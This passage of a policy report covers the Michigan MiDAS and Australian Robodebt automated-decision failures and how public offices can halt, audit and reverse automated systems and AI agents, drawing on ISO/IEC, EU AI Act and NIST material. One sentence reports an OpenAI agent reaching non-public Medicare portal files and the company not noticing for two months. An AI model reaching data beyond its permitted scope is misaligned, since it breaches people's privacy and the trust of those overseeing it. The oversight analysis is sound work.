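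Many people learned of the accusation only when the money was taken, after the deadline to appeal had passed. A count of appeals from those years would have missed them. Claimants who contested the accusations, their lawyers, journalists, and a federal lawsuit filed in 2015 exposed the problem. That year the agency stopped letting the program decide alone, and it later rechecked the program's old findings.

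The results of the recheck came out in 2016 and 2017. Of about 40,000 fraud findings that MiDAS had made without human involvement, roughly 85% were wrong. Staff had taken part in about 22,600 others, and 44% of those were wrong. In total, about 44,000 findings were wrong, and staff had taken part in nearly 10,000 of them. The agency hadn't assigned cases to staff at random, so the lower error rate may reflect differences in the cases rather than the effect of staff involvement.

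These are real error rates, because the agency looked at people who had never appealed as well as those who had. The figures took almost four years to become available.

The agency refunded about $21 million, but some of the accused had already lost their homes or gone bankrupt, which a refund couldn't undo. Only in 2022 did Michigan's highest court rule that claimants could sue the state for damages over violations of their constitutional rights. The state then agreed to pay $20 million to about 3,000 people, a small fraction of those it had wrongly accused.

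### Robodebt: winning appeals while the system carried on

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, checked whether people on benefits had under-reported their earnings. It took a person's annual income from the tax office and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. A student who earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost his job and claimed benefits, had an annual income of A$13,000. The program treated him as having earned A$500 in every fortnight, including those when he had truthfully reported nothing. The government counted the difference as undeclared income and asked him to disprove the resulting debt, which could require payslips several years old.

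This mistake was part of the method, so it affected anyone whose income varied, which is common among people who sometimes need benefits. The Federal Court of Australia found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them.

In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefits appeals, ruled that averaged income couldn't prove a debt. The government didn't challenge his rulings in a higher court, where a judge might have set a precedent, and the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level. The claimants in those cases won, but the government kept sending letters to everybody else. In a later court case, it dropped a woman's debt before a judge could rule on the method. In November 2019, more than two years after Carney's first decision, the government conceded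 that such debts were unlawful, and in May 2020 it promised refunds.

A reversal rate for those years would have given little warning, because each successful appeal was treated as one corrected case and not as proof that the method was wrong.

The government refunded the money, and a settlement added A$112 million in compensation, shared among several hundred thousand people. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. By then a royal commission had heard from the mothers of two young men who killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

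### One appeal or a check of every similar case

The benefits office's program pushed forty families with the same employer over the threshold on the same morning. If they appealed as often as Medicare Advantage patients do, about five would ask for a review, or seven at the higher rate for skilled nursing. Even if a reviewer corrected all of those cases, more than thirty families would still be without their rent money.

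Once a reviewer has found the double wage, however, the office doesn't need the other families to appeal. It can search its files for identical wages under two employer names, restore the benefits and then write to the families. This reaches people who are ill, afraid of officials or unaware of their rights, and it is cheaper than hearing forty appeals.

Automatic rechecking can't replace the right to appeal, though. The Michigan and Australian cases both depended on people who challenged the initial decisions. Many errors also have no common cause that a recheck could search for. A patient may need a nursing facility because she lives alone on the third floor, and that fact may not be in any database.

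Rechecking works best where the flaw is in a rule, as it was in Robodebt. Rechecking 4.1 million medical denials would require a clinician to read each file, which no insurer would do voluntarily. Rechecking a random sample of a few hundred denials that nobody appealed would cost much less and would show whether a larger recheck was worthwhile.

A general recheck may also find mistakes in people's favour. If the search for double wages also showed that the office had overpaid some families, others might be less willing to complain for fear of losing money. The office could avoid this by reopening old decisions only where that helps the affected person, and accepting the cost of the overpayments.

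The duty to search for similar cases should not depend on the goodwill of the office that made the mistake. Robodebt's officials continued the scheme despite having Carney's rulings. A law could require an agency to recheck all similar cases whenever a reviewer or tribunal finds a fault that isn't specific to one person, and to publish the finding even if the agency doesn't appeal. Colorado's and California's rules on human review, like the GDPR's right to human intervention, start with one person's request and don't require this. The agency would also need to record the reason for every reversal, because if the reviewer's note on the family's file reads only "suspension cancelled", nobody will know to look for the other thirty-nine cases.

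## Stopping a system and undoing its effects

Once a reviewer has traced the family's score of 87 to the double wage, the benefits office has to stop the program from suspending anyone else and put right the suspensions of forty families. A switch and someone authorized to use it may be enough to stop the program. To undo the suspensions, the office also needs records that it started keeping before anything went wrong.

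The OECD's principle 1.4 calls for mechanisms to override, repair or decommission a harmful system but does not specify how to build them. Under the OECD's definition of a system's life cycle, the decision to retire a system may come at any point while it operates, so an office needs a way to shut it down from the day of launch.

### What a stop button depends on

ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from two international standards bodies, sets two conditions for intervening in a running system. The system must show its state to the controller, and it must accept and carry out the controller's instructions. A button without a useful display fails the first condition. If the team leader's screen reads "running normally" while forty families with the same employer cross the threshold, she has no reason to press the button.

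Noticing a fault often takes much longer than stopping the program. Gaube and colleagues point out that monitoring gets worse when warning signs are hidden, delayed or scattered across systems. In the benefits office, the payroll team may know about the takeover, the caseworkers have the list of suspensions, and the call centre hears from the parents, but none of them sees the whole pattern.

If the program wrongly suspends *n* families a day, somebody notices after *d* days, and halting it takes another *h* days, about *n* × (*d* + *h*) families lose their money. With eight wrong suspensions a day and twenty days before anyone notices, that is about 160 families, whether the halt takes a minute or an hour. A daily count of suspensions per employer that revealed the fault after two days would spare about 144 of them.

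Someone must also know that stopping the program is their job. When Gaube and colleagues applied their oversight template to a hiring system, they found that two people formally shared the role, so each might leave the problem to the other. The office should name one person for every shift and let them stop the program without a second signature.

ISO/IEC defines the controller as an authorised human or "another external agent", which could be a monitoring program. A rule that halts suspensions after ten in one day from the same employer would have spared thirty of the forty families. A false alarm would delay some justified suspensions, so it seems sensible to let a machine stop the program and require a person to restart it.

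The specification also describes an "out of control state", in which a system can't receive or execute instructions, for example because it has lost its connection or run out of computing resources. A stop button inside the fraud program could fail along with it. The office could add a second switch in the payment system that makes it refuse every suspension order from the program. Staff should test both switches regularly, because otherwise they may discover a fault only when they need them.

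### When switching off is not safe

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a stop procedure to bring a system to a halt in a safe state. ISO/IEC defines a safe state as one that neither involves nor leads to unwanted consequences or a loss of control, and it counts uncertain states as unsafe.

By that definition, "off" may be unsafe for the benefits office. If the monthly payment run waits for the program to clear every claim, halting the program leaves every family without rent money, including those it had scored correctly. The office needs a fallback process, such as paying last month's amount while caseworkers check the most urgent files by hand. Caseworkers must still know how to decide a case without the score. The office should also list the claims it paid without a check so that it can examine them later.

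A stop can also interrupt the program halfway through a suspension. Suppose each suspension involves cancelling the payment, changing the claim's status and sending a letter. If the halt comes after the cancellation, the family loses its money, the claim is still marked "active", and nobody receives a letter that would prompt a complaint. Engineers prevent this with what ISO/IEC calls an atomic operation, which a system performs either completely or not at all. The office can group the database changes into one such operation and send the letter only once they have gone through.

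### What remains after the program stops

At eleven in the morning the team leader halts the program. No more families lose their benefit, but the forty suspensions remain in force. The father's file still shows two wages, and the office has recorded last month's payment as a debt. The council's tax office has received the score and withdrawn a discount because of it. If the program learns from past cases, its training data may now contain forty honest families marked as fraudulent.

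Restoring Friday's database backup would repair some of this but erase the births, moves and new jobs that other families have reported since. The office should instead add a correcting entry for each wrong one, as an accountant does, and leave the original visible. It has to fix the payroll comparison before it restores the payments, or the next monthly run will suspend the same families again.

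Copies of the data are harder to correct. Article 19 of the GDPR requires an organisation that corrects personal data to tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The tax office would therefore learn that the income figure was wrong, but Article 19 doesn't require it to restore the discount. If the tax office has passed the score on, the benefits office may not know who else holds it. An uncorrected copy can also put the old debt back on the family's file the next time the two offices exchange data.

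To trace and correct all this, the office would need the following records:

| Record | What the office can do with it |
|---|---|
| Program version, threshold and date of each run | Find every decision that came from the faulty version |
| Input data, with their source and the time of copying | Search for other families with two identical wages |
| Score and resulting decision | Separate families whom the error pushed over 80 from the rest |
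| The claim as it stood before the decision | Restore the right amount from the right date |
| Every action that followed, such as a cancelled payment, a letter or a debt | Reverse or correct each one |
| Everyone who received the score or the debt | Send them the correction |
| Who approved, cancelled or stopped something, and what they saw | Find out why nobody caught the error earlier |
| Each correction, its reason and the recipients' confirmations | Check that no family or copy is missing |

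An office also has to keep its records long enough to recheck old decisions. The AI Act requires a high-risk system's logs to be kept for at least six months, but Michigan finished rechecking its MiDAS fraud findings almost four years after the program started. An office that deleted its logs after six months would have lost most of what such a recheck needs. Keeping detailed files on everybody for years creates a privacy risk, so the office should restrict who can open them and delete them once the time for appeals and rechecks has passed.

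To address losses that correcting its own files won't undo, such as the loan interest, the office also needs a budget for compensation and perhaps a caseworker who writes to the landlord.

### What the standards specify

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It calls for mechanisms, and people with clear responsibility, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use. An organisation's plans for monitoring a system after launch should also cover appeal and override, decommissioning, incident response and recovery. These measures cover more than a stop button does, but the framework leaves each organisation to decide how quickly it must recover and what counts as recovery.

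ISO/IEC's specification goes into more engineering detail, covering the handover of control from a system to a person, the cost of intervening, and tests of whether the controls work. Its definition of that cost includes side effects, which for the benefits office would include the real fraud that continues while the program is off. But controllability concerns the system's own state, so a controller could fully restore the fraud program while the father's debt stayed in another office's files.

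The European standard on human oversight is still a draft. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, lists the draft's publication date as 7 August 2026 and the end of the German public consultation as 7 October. The draft's contents list has separate clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing an output and on moving a system to a safe state. Other clauses cover the time available to react, testing for automation bias, and what to do when real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. The draft is mainly for providers, so the benefits office would depend on its supplier to build these functions in.

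If the European Commission finds that a standard accurately reflects the AI Act, it can publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Following the standard remains voluntary, but providers who do so are then presumed to comply, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Arthur Cox, reported on 2 December that the first AI Act standard to reach this stage concerns quality management. Providers still have no such standard for their stop and reversal functions.

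The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have tried to speed up delayed AI standards by letting them skip the final vote if the consultation goes well. Drafters then deal with comments in the next version (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). If the human oversight draft takes this route, a clause on reversal that commenters find too weak may not be strengthened until the second edition.

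The drafts on record-keeping are at a similar stage. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which went out for comment in May, groups the events to log by purpose, such as analysing hazardous situations, monitoring a system after sale and helping deployers watch its operation. It lists the people who review an output among the things to log only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. A provider could probably satisfy the other purposes without recording which offices received a family's score, so a benefits office should require that record in its contract.

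A related international draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI system logging* (2025), is planned for publication in June 2027. That would leave providers less than six months before the AI Act's main duties for systems like the fraud score apply. Legislators postponed those duties partly because the standards were late, but they chose fixed dates, so another delay in the standards won't automatically postpone the duties again, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). High-risk systems already in use when the duties take effect generally fall under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, though a separate rule covers systems intended for public authorities. A bank could therefore keep running an older credit-scoring program that lacks the new controls.

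Spain's AI supervisory agency has not waited. AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025) gives organisations practical recommendations until the European standard is ready.

### Agents that take many actions in a row

The fraud program takes one action on each family's claim, while an AI agent, usually built around a language model, pursues a goal by taking a series of actions with other software. To resolve the mismatch in the father's file, an agent might read the payroll data, email his employer, change his recorded income, suspend the benefit and pass a debt to a collection firm. An early mistake carries over into the later actions, and by the time somebody noticed the suspension, the employer would already know that the father was under suspicion.

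Late detection also gives an agent more time to act. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal, and the company learned of it only in August.

Some of the agent's steps are easy to take back and others aren't, so they need different controls:

| Step | Can the office take it back? | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Read payroll data | No, and reading the wrong person's data is itself a breach | Access to this family's records only |
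| Change the recorded income | Yes, if the old figure survives | Keep every earlier version |
| Suspend the benefit | Fully, until the rent is due | Wait five days before the suspension takes effect |
| Email the employer | No | The agent writes a draft and a caseworker sends it |
| Pass a debt to a collection firm | Only partly | A caseworker approves it first |
| Delete old payslips | Only from a copy | Move them to an archive instead |

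**Limits on scope** work even if nobody is watching, because an agent with no access to the debt system can't create a debt. They probably take the fewest resources of any protection, but they also restrict what the agent can do.

**Delayed execution** gives people time to cancel a step, but it helps only if they notice the mistake before the delay ends. In the earlier example, with eight wrong suspensions a day and twenty days before anyone notices, a five-day delay would protect the last forty families and leave 120 without money. If the office noticed within two days, the same delay would protect all of them. The delay also lets real fraud continue for five more days.

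Reversible operations include drafting, archiving and changing a record whose earlier versions are kept. A step can still become irreversible when somebody else relies on it. The office can restore the father's old income figure at any time, but if the tax office copies the wrong figure at midnight, restoring the old one no longer undoes the whole effect.

Stopping an agent is more complicated than stopping a scoring program because the agent may have scheduled messages for the next day or passed tasks to other agents. The office needs to cancel these, withdraw the agent's access to its systems and read the log to see which steps the agent completed. Gaube and colleagues warn that real-time oversight may be infeasible when several agents interact, which makes limits set in advance more important.

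### Approval for the steps that nobody can undo

**Approval before a step** is the strongest of these controls and the slowest. Suppose an agent handles 200 files a day and takes 60 actions on each. If a caseworker spends 20 seconds approving each action, the 12,000 approvals take almost 67 hours, which would occupy about eleven caseworkers working six hours a day. Under the same assumptions, eight caseworkers could carefully review the 200 files manually, so the office would be better off without the agent.

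People may also stop reading approval requests. Anthropic, the company behind the coding agent Claude Code, reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of its permission prompts. Like a low override rate, that figure alone doesn't show how carefully they checked. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published a month earlier, the company reported that new users let the agent work without asking for approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, although the figures don't show whether they stepped in at the right moments. Programmers can usually restore an earlier version of their code, which makes this way of working less risky for them than for a benefits office.

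The usual reply to the objection about speed is to require human approval only for the few steps that nobody can fully undo. Anthropic estimated that about 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface were irreversible. The company classified the actions itself, and the share would be higher in an office that sends letters and collects debts. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, voluntary guidance that the government published in January 2026, recommends limiting the tools and data an agent can reach and requiring human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before an irreversible action.

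In the benefits office, suppose the agent continues payments on 80 of the 200 files and proposes suspending the other 120. If caseworkers review only the proposed suspensions, at ten minutes each, the reviews take 20 hours. That requires four caseworkers, half as many as the manual process, and a person still decides each case before a family's payments stop.

This reply is convincing as long as the office doesn't classify suspensions as reversible just to avoid the approvals. As with UNESCO's paragraph 26, someone outside the office should be able to check the classification.

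Approval at the last step also lets the caseworker catch only the errors she can see from there. The agent added the two identical wages together several steps earlier, so her screen has to show that step as well as the proposed suspension.
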